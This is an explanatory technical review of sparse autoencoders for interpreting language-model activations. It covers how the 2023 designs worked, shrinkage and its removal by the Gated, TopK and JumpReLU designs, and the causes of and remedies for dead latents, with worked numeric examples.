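# Did newer sparse autoencoder designs fix the faults found in the early ones?

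## How the 2023 sparse autoencoders worked and what critics found wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person may be able to interpret. Two papers published within weeks of each other brought the method into wide use: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023). Other researchers, and often the designers themselves, soon measured faults in both designs, and most redesigns since 2024 try to fix at least one of them.

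### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is a vector called the activation. Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

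The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. In this account, a feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others appear to be slightly present too. Sparsity keeps interference low because most features are absent from most tokens, so two overlapping features seldom occur together.

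*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a simple example in which two features share a single number, equal to the first feature minus the second. A value of 1 means the first is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature appears independently on 5 percent of tokens, that happens on one token in 400. But the rule for recovering the features from this number has to treat positive and negative values differently. A purely linear rule accounts for at most half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are.

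Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on artificial data and observed superposition. A network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but stored extra ones at overlapping angles when they were rare. In full-sized language models, superposition is an inference, though a well-supported one, and neurons can respond to several features without it. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other, which therefore don't overlap, will both show up in every neuron if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

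### The 2023 design

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, a sparse autoencoder can be used to look for that set. It expands the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each number in the list belongs to a latent, a unit with a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. The 2023 papers also call latents "features", but the two terms are better kept separate because it is uncertain whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

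In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are:

```
encoder:   f = ReLU( E(x − b) + c )
decoder:   x̂ = D f + b
loss:      ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ ‖f‖₁
```

Here x is the activation and f is the list of latent strengths. The matrix E has one row per latent, and multiplying by it measures how well the activation lines up with each row. The vector c holds one bias per latent, which acts as a firing threshold when it is negative. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The columns of D are the latents' directions, b is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and x̂ is the reconstruction.

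The loss has two parts. The first, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, λ‖f‖₁, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the latent strengths and λ sets its weight in the loss. The penalty uses this sum in place of the number of active latents, a more direct measure of sparsity, because a count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. Each column of D has length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller.

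Training uses no labels. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on them. They mostly analyzed a dictionary with 4,096 latents. Cunningham and colleagues used the same loss on two somewhat larger models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They made E and D transposes of each other, so that each latent detects and writes the same direction. Bricken and colleagues let E and D differ because they had found that latents with similar directions work better when their encoder rows point further apart, which keeps one latent from firing on inputs that belong to the other.

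### One activation, worked through

In a small example, the activation has two numbers, x = (3, 1.5), and the dictionary has three latents. The encoder rows equal the decoder directions, b is zero, every latent has a bias of −0.5, and λ is 0.1.

| Latent | Direction | Alignment with x, plus bias | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
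| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −3 − 0.5 = −3.5 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2.5 times the first direction to 1 times the second, which gives x̂ = (2.5, 1). Each number is 0.5 too low, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The strengths add up to 3.5, so the penalty is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The loss on this token is 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. Training repeats this calculation over a very large number of activations, adjusting E, D, b and c slightly each time to lower the average loss.

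### The basic measures

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The token above has two; a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary.

The fraction of variance unexplained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction misses. It is the reconstruction's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the average in the example is (0, 0), that guess has a squared error of 9 + 2.25 = 11.25. The autoencoder's squared error is 0.5, so the fraction is 0.5 / 11.25, or about 4 percent. In practice, both errors are summed over many tokens before dividing.

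Loss recovered is about behaviour instead. One runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the true activation and checks how much worse it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, give the formula:

```
loss recovered = (H_sae − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)
```

H_orig is the prediction loss of the intact model, H_sae is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 3, 3.2 and 13, the score is 98 percent. The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues reached 79 percent, and their widest reached 94.5 percent.

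A high score on this measure can make a reconstruction seem better than it is. The baseline for the score is the network with its activations set to zero, which damages predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2 percent. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Wright and Sharkey (2024) note in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* that when Cunningham and colleagues used the earlier design on layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among.

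### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

The early autoencoders still found latents that were easier to interpret than neurons. One latent in the Anthropic dictionary fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98 percent of those on which it fires strongly. One author also graded latents and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, and the median interval of a latent's activation range scored 12. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description where the latent would fire. Their latents scored clearly higher than the alternatives in early layers, but barely higher in the last layer.

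None of this shows whether a dictionary as a whole holds the right features. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had looked for a single number to guide their work and found nothing satisfactory. The closest commonly used measure is the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction. Gao and colleagues, and later Karvonen and colleagues, describe a case in which it fails completely.

If a dictionary could be arbitrarily wide, it could hold so many latents that one of them would point almost exactly along any given activation. Each token would then need only that one latent, so L0 would be 1, almost no variance would be unexplained, and loss recovered would be almost 100 percent. But the dictionary would be a catalogue of whole activations rather than a list of the features in them. A French sentence about algebra and a French sentence about cooking would activate unrelated latents, with no shared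 latent for French. Real dictionaries are finite and far less extreme, but the case shows that a score can improve because the catalogue is finer or because the features are truer, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### The four complaints

Shrinkage occurs when an autoencoder systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present. In the worked example, the two strengths came out 0.5 too low. Wright and Sharkey raised the problem in February 2024, calling it "feature suppression". Anthropic's researchers agreed that month in an update on their Transformer Circuits Thread that high loss recovery would probably depend on solving it.

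A dead latent never fires over a long run of text, often 10 million tokens, so it takes up a place in the dictionary without being used. Bricken and colleagues reported 168 dead latents out of 4,096 in October 2023. By June 2024, Gao and colleagues had found that up to 90 percent of latents were dead when they took no steps to prevent this.

Feature splitting and feature absorption both concern how a dictionary divides concepts among its latents. Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023 but did not treat it as much of a fault. In their example, one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three and then many more as the dictionary grew. In September 2024, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A general latent fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent represents them instead. For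 example, a latent for words beginning with S fails to fire on "short".

Dark matter is the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues found that their error curves fitted much better if they assumed the error levels off above zero. Joshua Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, later studied dark matter directly and found that part of it is predictable.

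### When a fault counts as resolved

A fault counts as resolved when a direct measure of it is lower in the new design than in the old one at the same sparsity, people who did not design the fix confirm this, and no equally serious fault replaces it.

The measure has to be direct because reconstruction can improve without the features improving, as the unlimited dictionary shows. Matched sparsity means comparing two designs at the same L0. A dictionary that uses 200 latents per token will usually reconstruct activations better than one that uses 50, regardless of design. Karvonen and colleagues advise training each new design alongside comparable baselines at several L0 levels, from 20 to 200, because many test scores change with sparsity alone.

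Independent confirmation matters because designers choose their own settings and baselines. Shi and colleagues found that published comparisons of two of the 2024 redesigns, Gated and TopK, differ in how they match width, score reconstruction and handle dead latents, and give conflicting results on how many latents die. Fixing one fault can also make another worse. The simplest way to improve poor reconstruction is to widen the dictionary. When Karvonen and colleagues widened theirs from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, reconstruction improved in all seven designs they tested, but absorption got worse in six of them.

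## Shrinkage and its removal by Gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs (2024)

Shrinkage follows directly from the 2023 training loss, as a few lines of algebra show for a single feature. The same algebra suggests a fix, which is to stop the sparsity penalty from acting on how strongly latents fire. The Gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs from 2024 do this in different ways.

### Where shrinkage comes from

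Suppose that a feature is present with strength g, that one latent points exactly along it, and that no other feature interferes. If the latent fires with strength a, the squared error is (g − a)² and the L1 penalty is λa. Training looks for the strength that minimises their sum:

```
loss(a)  = (g − a)² + λa
slope    = −2(g − a) + λ
slope is 0 when  a = g − λ/2
```

The reconstruction is perfect when a equals g, but reducing a slightly from there adds almost nothing to the squared error and lowers the penalty in proportion to the reduction. The loss is lowest when a is λ/2 below g. A strength cannot be negative, so any feature with g below λ/2 gets a strength of 0.

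If λ is 0.4, the cut is 0.2. A feature with g = 1 gets a strength of 0.8 and a loss of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, which is lower than the loss of 0.4 at the correct strength. For a feature with g = 0.15, the formula gives −0.05, so the latent stays at 0 and the loss is 0.0225, compared with 0.06 at the correct strength. This weak feature is missing from the reconstruction even though the dictionary has a perfect latent for it. The cut is the same for every feature, so it matters less for strong ones, and a feature with g = 10 loses only 2 percent of its strength.

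*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a related problem with ReLU. Because features interfere, a latent often lines up slightly with an activation even when its own feature is absent. With ReLU, the encoder can keep the latent at zero on those tokens only by lowering the latent's bias, which also reduces its strength on tokens where the feature is present. The bias of −0.5 in the previous section's worked example had this effect.

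### The first measurements and the first remedy

In February 2024, Wright and Sharkey derived the constant cut for a slightly different loss, which averages the squared error over the d numbers in the activation. The cut is then λd/2, or about 0.51 with their settings of λ = 0.002 and d = 512.

They trained a dictionary of 2,048 latents on the output of each of the six layers of Pythia-70M and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. The reconstructions averaged 84 to 89 percent of the original length in the first five layers and more than 99 percent in the last.

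To repair the autoencoder after training, they multiplied each latent's strength by its own scale factor and trained these factors without the sparsity penalty. They kept the encoder frozen, because far more latents became active when they trained it too. The scale factors alone reduced the squared error by 6 percent and closed 16 percent of the perplexity gap between the intact model and the model running on reconstructions. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9 and 24 percent.

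Wright and Sharkey's results only partly match the derivation. As it predicts, weak features needed larger scale factors than strong ones. It also predicts that a feature's frequency does not affect its scale factor, because tokens without the feature add nothing to the loss. But latents that fired more often needed more scaling up, which Wright and Sharkey could not explain.

### Gated: separating whether from how strongly

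In the 2023 design, a single number determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split this number in two and applied the sparsity penalty only to the part that determines whether the latent fires. In the notation of the previous section, the encoder becomes:

```
gate:       π = E(x − b) + c_gate
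magnitude:  m = ReLU( s · E(x − b) + c_mag )
strength:   f = m where π is above 0, and 0 elsewhere
```

The two paths share the directions in E. Each latent has its own positive scale s and two biases, so the design has only two more parameters per latent than the old one.

Training the gate takes some care. The gate is either open or closed, which gives training no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the gate's value π, with negative numbers set to zero, in two extra terms of the loss:

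```
loss:  ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ ‖ReLU(π)‖₁  +  ‖x − x̂_gate‖²
```

The middle term is the L1 penalty, which pushes gates to close. The last term pushes useful gates to stay open, using a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, built from the gate values instead of the strengths. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the penalized gate values cannot distort the dictionary.

In the earlier example, the activation was (3, 1.5), and its dot products with the three latents were 3, 1.5 and −3. Suppose each gate has a bias of −0.5, each magnitude bias is 0, and s is 1. The gate values are then 2.5, 1 and −3.5, so the first two gates open. The magnitude path gives strengths of 3 and 1.5, and the reconstruction is exact. The total loss is still 0.85, but all of it now comes from the gate. The gate values are still too low, but this no longer lowers the strengths.

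The second reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by up to 50 percent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the older design 50 percent more latents to make the comparison fair.

### TopK: fixing the number of active latents

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their encoder computes how well each latent lines up with the activation, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared error plus an auxiliary term for dead latents. In the example, k = 2 keeps the values 3 and 1.5 unchanged, so the reconstruction is again exact. The idea comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey.

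TopK also lets researchers set L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, they have to try several values of λ to reach a given L0, which makes comparisons at matched sparsity slow.

TopK's drawback is that it gives every token exactly k latents, however much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues call this probably suboptimal and would prefer to fix only the average. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed later in 2024, fixes only the average during training. It ranks the latents of all the tokens in a batch together and keeps the highest, an average of k per token, so a token with a lot to represent can use more than k and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the latents active on one token do not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

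Gao and colleagues also found that a trained TopK autoencoder's reconstructions get worse when it uses many more latents than it did in training, as if it had overfitted to k. Adding a second loss term, computed with four times as many latents, fixed this but made reconstructions at the original k slightly less accurate.

### JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. Below the threshold the strength is zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged. The loss is

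```
‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ ‖f‖₀
```

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents. This penalizes L0 itself, so a latent adds λ to the loss whether it fires weakly or strongly.

A count changes in jumps, which is the same difficulty that led the 2023 papers to use L1. If θ rises from 0.60 to 0.61, only tokens where the latent's value lies between those two numbers are affected, so the slope on any single token is almost always zero. But over a very large number of tokens, a few always fall in that band, so the average loss does have a slope.

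Suppose again that λ is 0.4 and no other features interfere. Raising θ from 0.60 to 0.61 silences the latent on tokens where its strength is between those values. On each of these tokens, the squared error rises by about 0.36 and the penalty falls by 0.4, so the total loss falls. Raising θ stops reducing the loss when the squared strength equals λ, at θ = √0.4, or about 0.63.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope from the tokens whose values lie within a small window around the threshold. They use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the true jump when computing the autoencoder's output but substitutes a made-up slope when computing how to adjust θ. They show that this substitute amounts to a standard statistical estimate of the true slope of the average loss. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds,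 and the other parameters train only to reduce the reconstruction error.

Glen Taggart tried a similar thresholding rule earlier in 2024, with a different substitute for the slope. Gao and colleagues found that his version reconstructed activations less well than TopK at the same L0.

### Why a hard threshold leaves strengths intact

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) puts these designs into one framework. It treats an autoencoder as an approximate way to find the strengths that best reconstruct an activation under a given sparsity penalty. A standard way to solve this problem is proximal gradient descent, which starts with all strengths at zero, takes a step that reduces the error, and then applies a correction that depends on the penalty. One round of this has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's encoder.

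With an L1 penalty, the correction subtracts a constant from every value and sets negative results to zero, which is ReLU with a shift. With an L0 penalty, it sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are, which is JumpReLU. A strict limit of k active latents gives TopK. The table applies the three corrections to four features at right angles to one another, with λ = 0.4 and the loss used above. (Zhu and colleagues halve the squared error, so their formulas have a cut of λ where this one has λ/2.)

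| True strength | L1 penalty | L0 penalty | TopK with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the L1 penalty leaves three latents active and the others leave two. Getting down to two with L1 requires raising λ to 1, which reduces the surviving strengths to 0.5 and 0.2. The squared error is then 0.77, compared with 0.27 for the L0 penalty or TopK. So with the same number of active latents, the L1 design has a larger error, even though it picks the same two.

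This explains why a hard threshold has no built-in tendency to shrink strengths. A trained autoencoder can still get them wrong, because real features overlap and a single step then only approximates the best answer.

### Direct tests of shrinkage

Wright and Sharkey's comparison of lengths can overstate shrinkage, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in the Gated paper, because an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than the original even without shrinkage. For example, if the activation is (3, 1.5), an autoencoder that gives the first feature its correct strength but misses the second produces (3, 0), which has only 89 percent of the original length. This may account for some of the shortfall on Pythia-70M.

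The Gated paper therefore uses a relative reconstruction bias, γ:

```
γ = average of ‖x̂‖²  /  average of x̂ · x
```

The dot product x̂ · x multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the smallest squared error possible from scaling them all by the same factor, so γ is 1 if there is no overall bias and below 1 if they are systematically too small. For (3, 0), γ is 9/9 = 1. For the reconstruction (2.5, 1) from the original worked example, it is 7.25/9, or about 0.81. Making that reconstruction 24 percent larger would reduce its squared error from 0.5 to 0.08.

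On a one-layer model, γ was close to 1 for Gated autoencoders but below 1 for the older design, where it fell further as λ increased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same pattern on Pythia-2.8B. But γ is a single average, so errors in individual latents could cancel out and not show up in it.

Gao and colleagues tested the strengths more directly. They used the encoder to find which latents were active, then kept that set and the decoder fixed while searching for the strengths that minimized squared error. In ReLU autoencoders, the best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected if L1 had pushed them down. In TopK autoencoders, the adjustments were smaller and raised the strengths about as much as they lowered them. The search reduced the error in both designs, so TopK's strengths were not optimal, but they were not systematically low.

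### What removing shrinkage improved

The new designs reconstruct activations considerably better at the same L0. At many of the sites Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested, Gated needed about half as many active latents as the older design for the same loss recovered. Gao and colleagues found TopK comparable to Gated on GPT-2 small. In the JumpReLU paper's tests on Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than Gated and at least as well as TopK.

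The two direct tests suggest that correcting the latents' strengths explains only part of these gains. The Gated paper reports an experiment that froze the directions of a trained autoencoder of the older design and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of Gated's improvement. In the OpenAI experiment, finding the best strengths for the active latents of a ReLU autoencoder also closed only part of the gap to TopK.

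The rest of Gated's gain probably comes from better directions. During training, the L1 penalty affects the encoder and decoder as well as the strengths, and correcting the strengths later cannot undo its effect on the other two. Another experiment in the Gated paper supports this explanation. Performance fell when the second reconstruction could change the decoder, which let the penalized gate values influence the dictionary.

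Part of the gap could also be an artefact of how one counts active latents. ReLU autoencoders tend to have many latents that fire very weakly, raising L0 but contributing little to the reconstruction. The Gated paper acknowledges that dropping them after training might close some of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a low penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a higher penalty, which makes this more plausible.

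There is less evidence that the latents became easier to interpret. For the Gated paper, raters judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B without knowing which design each came from. They marked each latent as interpretable (scored 2), possibly interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than latents from the older design, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated latents are at least comparable to the older ones but not clearly better. In the JumpReLU paper, five raters judged 405 latents and gave similar ratings to Gated, TopK and JumpReLU.

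One automated test did favour TopK over ReLU. Gao and colleagues described latents by short patterns of tokens and checked how well the patterns predicted where each latent fires. The patterns predicted more than 1.5 times as large a share of the true firings for TopK as for ReLU, with slightly more false alarms. This is probably because TopK's threshold removes weak, spurious firings that fit no pattern. Rescaling the firing strengths of a ReLU autoencoder would not remove them.

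The hard thresholds also introduced a smaller problem. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders have more latents that fire on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated ones do, and these latents tend to be less interpretable. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they made up less than 0.06 percent of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of about 131,000 latents.

### Whether shrinkage returns in later designs

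Shrinkage can return in any design that penalizes latents according to their strength. End-to-end training, which Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the autoencoder to preserve the language model's predictions rather than to copy its activations. This does not prevent shrinkage if the sparsity penalty is still L1, because lowering a latent's strength slightly from its best value reduces the penalty with almost no loss of accuracy.

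Chaudhry, Yano and Monod bring back the L1 penalty in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They aim mainly to reduce dead latents, and they avoid hard thresholds because these don't provide a smooth gradient for training. Their "adaptive elastic net" gives each latent its own L1 weight and adds a small penalty on squared activation strengths. They say the adaptive weights eliminate shrinkage, and they prove this for an idealized case in which the penalty on every real feature approaches zero.

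In practice the penalty does not fade for most latents. Each latent's penalty weight depends on how its average activity compares with that of the most active 5 percent of the dictionary. Any latent less active than this group gets a weight above 1, so it is penalized more heavily than under a uniform L1 with the same λ.

The measurements on Pythia-70M show that some shrinkage remains. At an L0 of about 128, the elastic-net reconstructions had 87.6 percent of the original size, measured by summing absolute values, against 95.4 percent for TopK. These figures need the same caution as Wright and Sharkey's, since errors alone can make reconstructions smaller. A rough correction is possible because an unbiased reconstruction that explains a share v of the variance should have at least about √v of the original length. The elastic net explained 85.4 percent of the variance, which gives a minimum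 of about 92 percent, and its reconstructions were clearly smaller. TopK explained 90.4 percent, which gives about 95 percent, so errors alone can account for its shortfall. An outside group trained these autoencoders, and the results support Gao and colleagues' finding that TopK does not shrink strengths.

Other designs allow a latent to have a negative strength. Zhu and colleagues observe that ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all prevent this, so a pair of opposites such as male and female needs two latents. Their design, AbsTopK, keeps the k values furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design with a gate that opens when its value is far enough from zero in either direction.

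They tested it on artificial data, where the true strengths were known. The data had 128 known directions, each of which could be present positively or negatively. They then calculated the factor by which the recovered strengths had to be multiplied to match the true ones. For positive strengths, the factor was 1.24 with an L1-style rule that subtracts a constant, 1.04 with the sign-aware gate, and 1.02 with an ordinary Gated autoencoder that had twice as many latents, enough for one per sign. The factors for negative strengths were similar. This is a stronger test of Gated than measuring γ on a language model, where nobody knows the true strengths, and it was again done by people who did not design the method.

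On real language models, Wieciech and colleagues estimated the factors from the activations. The median was about 1.00 for AbsTopK but between 2 and 3 for the sign-aware gate. They attribute the gate's higher median to how it selects latents, not to L1 shrinkage. That is plausible, because the penalty in their design never acts on the strengths directly. But a researcher who uses those strengths to measure how strongly a feature is present would still get numbers that are too low.

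## Dead latents, from resampling to auxiliary losses (2023 to 2026)

The 2024 designs let a latent fire at the right strength, but many latents in a large dictionary are dead, meaning they never fire. Dead latents rarely recover by themselves, because training adjusts a latent only on tokens where it fires.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training changes each number in the autoencoder according to the slope of the loss. For a latent with encoder row e, decoder direction d and strength f, the slopes in the 2023 design are:

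```
slope for d:   −2 f (x − x̂)
slope for e:   [ −2 d · (x − x̂) + λ ] (x − b)    if the latent fires
               0                                  if it does not
```

When the latent is silent, f is 0 and both slopes are zero, as is the slope for the latent's own bias. If the latent is silent on every token, nothing in it changes, however large the reconstruction error is. In the first section's worked example, the third latent pointed along (−0.6, −0.8) and was silent on the activation (3, 1.5). The reconstruction was too low by (0.5, 0.5), but this error could not move the latent. That does no harm if the latent fires on other tokens.

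*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dead latent. The first kind has a negative value before thresholding on every token, and only a change in the shared offset b can revive it. The second kind occurs in TopK autoencoders, when a latent's value is sometimes positive but never among the k largest. A change in b can revive this kind too, but so can a weakening of the competing latents.

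Latents can start out dead or die during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several causes. A latent may start in a direction where few activations lie, or a strong sparsity penalty may silence it before it becomes useful. Other latents may already have captured the common patterns, leaving it little to improve.

Dead latents waste computing power because the encoder still calculates a value for each of them on every token. The encoder's calculations took up much of the training compute in Gao and colleagues' optimized code. Reconstruction also gets worse because the dictionary is effectively smaller. If 70 percent of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, only 9,600 latents remain, and some may have to combine several concepts.

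### How many latents died

Anthropic's 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were live and roughly 65 percent were dead. Gao and colleagues' figure of up to 90 percent comes from a dictionary of 2 million latents for GPT-2 small, trained without countermeasures. Both groups counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens.

The cutoff affects these counts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests treating latents that fire on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens as dead. By that rule, a latent for an obscure subject that fires once in a million tokens would be dead even if it works perfectly, though it would be live by the first rule.

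### Four remedies

Bricken and colleagues used resampling in 2023. At intervals during training, they gave dead latents new starting values based on activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, so these latents restarted where there was a large error to reduce. But resampling interrupts training, and researchers have to choose when and how often to do it.

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, which adjust dead latents gradually instead of replacing them. The method builds an extra reconstruction from the dead latents and uses its error to give them a gradient.

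A third remedy is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Cunningham and colleagues had kept the two matched throughout training, whereas Gao and colleagues matched them only at the start and then let them change independently. This initialization probably helps because a latent that fires then adds something the activation contains. If the latent's encoder and decoder directions were unrelated, its contribution would increase the error about as often as it reduced it, and training could stop the latent from firing.

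Gao and colleagues combined this start with an auxiliary loss similar to ghost gradients:

```
leftover error:   r = x − x̂
total loss:       ‖x − x̂‖²  +  α ‖r − r̂‖²
```

Here r̂ approximates the leftover error using only dead latents, typically the 512 with the highest values on that token. The weight α is typically 1/32. Dead latents therefore learn to represent what the live ones miss, and some become useful enough to fire normally. The extra term adds only about 10 percent to the computation, because the encoder has already calculated the values it uses.

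With both measures, 7 percent of the latents in OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 were dead, or about 1.1 million, which left nearly 15 million live. Anthropic's dictionary had fewer live latents despite being more than twice as wide, although the two dictionaries were for different language models.

### Whether TopK deserves the credit

TopK alone does not prevent dead latents, although OpenAI's paper presented it together with a low death rate. The 90 percent figure comes from a TopK autoencoder with k = 32. When Gao and colleagues tested their countermeasures separately, they attributed most of the improvement to the auxiliary loss and the matched start.

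The paper's ReLU autoencoders support the same conclusion. Those for GPT-2 small used resampling four times during training, while those for GPT-4 used warm-up, gradually raising the L1 penalty over the first 5 percent of training. According to the paper's appendix, these ReLU autoencoders generally had no more dead latents than the TopK ones.

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare two penalties for training Gated autoencoders. With the original L1 penalty, they needed resampling to train the autoencoders effectively. They no longer needed it once the penalty multiplied each latent's strength by the length of its decoder direction. The gate was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the loss. JumpReLU had few dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss, which suggests that the design can matter too, but TopK depended on its training recipe to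 limit dead latents.

### Dead latents at low L0

The auxiliary loss does not always prevent dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on artificial data with known features. At an L0 of 15, less than half the true average of 34 active features, dead latents increased in BatchTopK autoencoders and especially in Matryoshka ones, even with the auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as live. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think training had settled into a poor solution.

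The standard auxiliary loss gives some dead latents in Matryoshka autoencoders a poor training signal. These autoencoders are nested, so the first 128 latents must reconstruct activations on their own, then the first 512, and so on. The loss trains every dead latent on the error left by the whole dictionary, but a dead latent among the first 128 belongs to a much smaller dictionary with a much larger error.

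Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each nested part of the Matryoshka SAE its own auxiliary loss, based on that part's error. This reduced the number of dead latents, most clearly at low L0, but did not eliminate them. They attribute much of the Matryoshka SAE's weaker performance at low L0 to the remaining dead latents.

Ordinary L1 autoencoders did not have this problem in the same tests. They used no auxiliary loss, only a penalty that increased gradually over the first third of training. The older design can therefore have fewer dead latents than its successors when trained carefully.

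### Activation outliers

Simon and colleagues found that the same TopK design and settings produced almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 percent on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They traced the difference to the average activation. In some models, a few of the numbers in the activation are large on every input and hardly vary. A latent's value then has a constant part and a part that depends on the input:

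```
e · x  =  e · μ  +  e · (x − μ)
```

Here μ is the average activation. If e points away from μ, the first part can be so negative that no input makes the total positive, which leaves the latent dead before training begins.

The third latent in the earlier example shows how this happens. If the average activation is (3, 1.5) and individual activations stay close to it, the latent never fires. On the activation (2, 0.5), for example, its value is −1.6 − 0.5 = −2.1. Subtracting the average first leaves (−1, −1), and the value becomes 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the latent fires.

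Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random starting directions, they derive the share of latents that are negative on every input:

```
share dead at the start  ≈  Φ(−C / γ)
```

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value, and C is about 4.26 for a check of 100,000 activations. The share of dead latents is practically zero at γ = 1 and 39 percent at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. It cannot exceed half, because about half of random directions point towards the average activation. TopK can leave many more latents dead, because it selects the same few on every input. If 64 of 8,192 latents can fire on each token, the dead share approaches 99.2 percent as γ grows.

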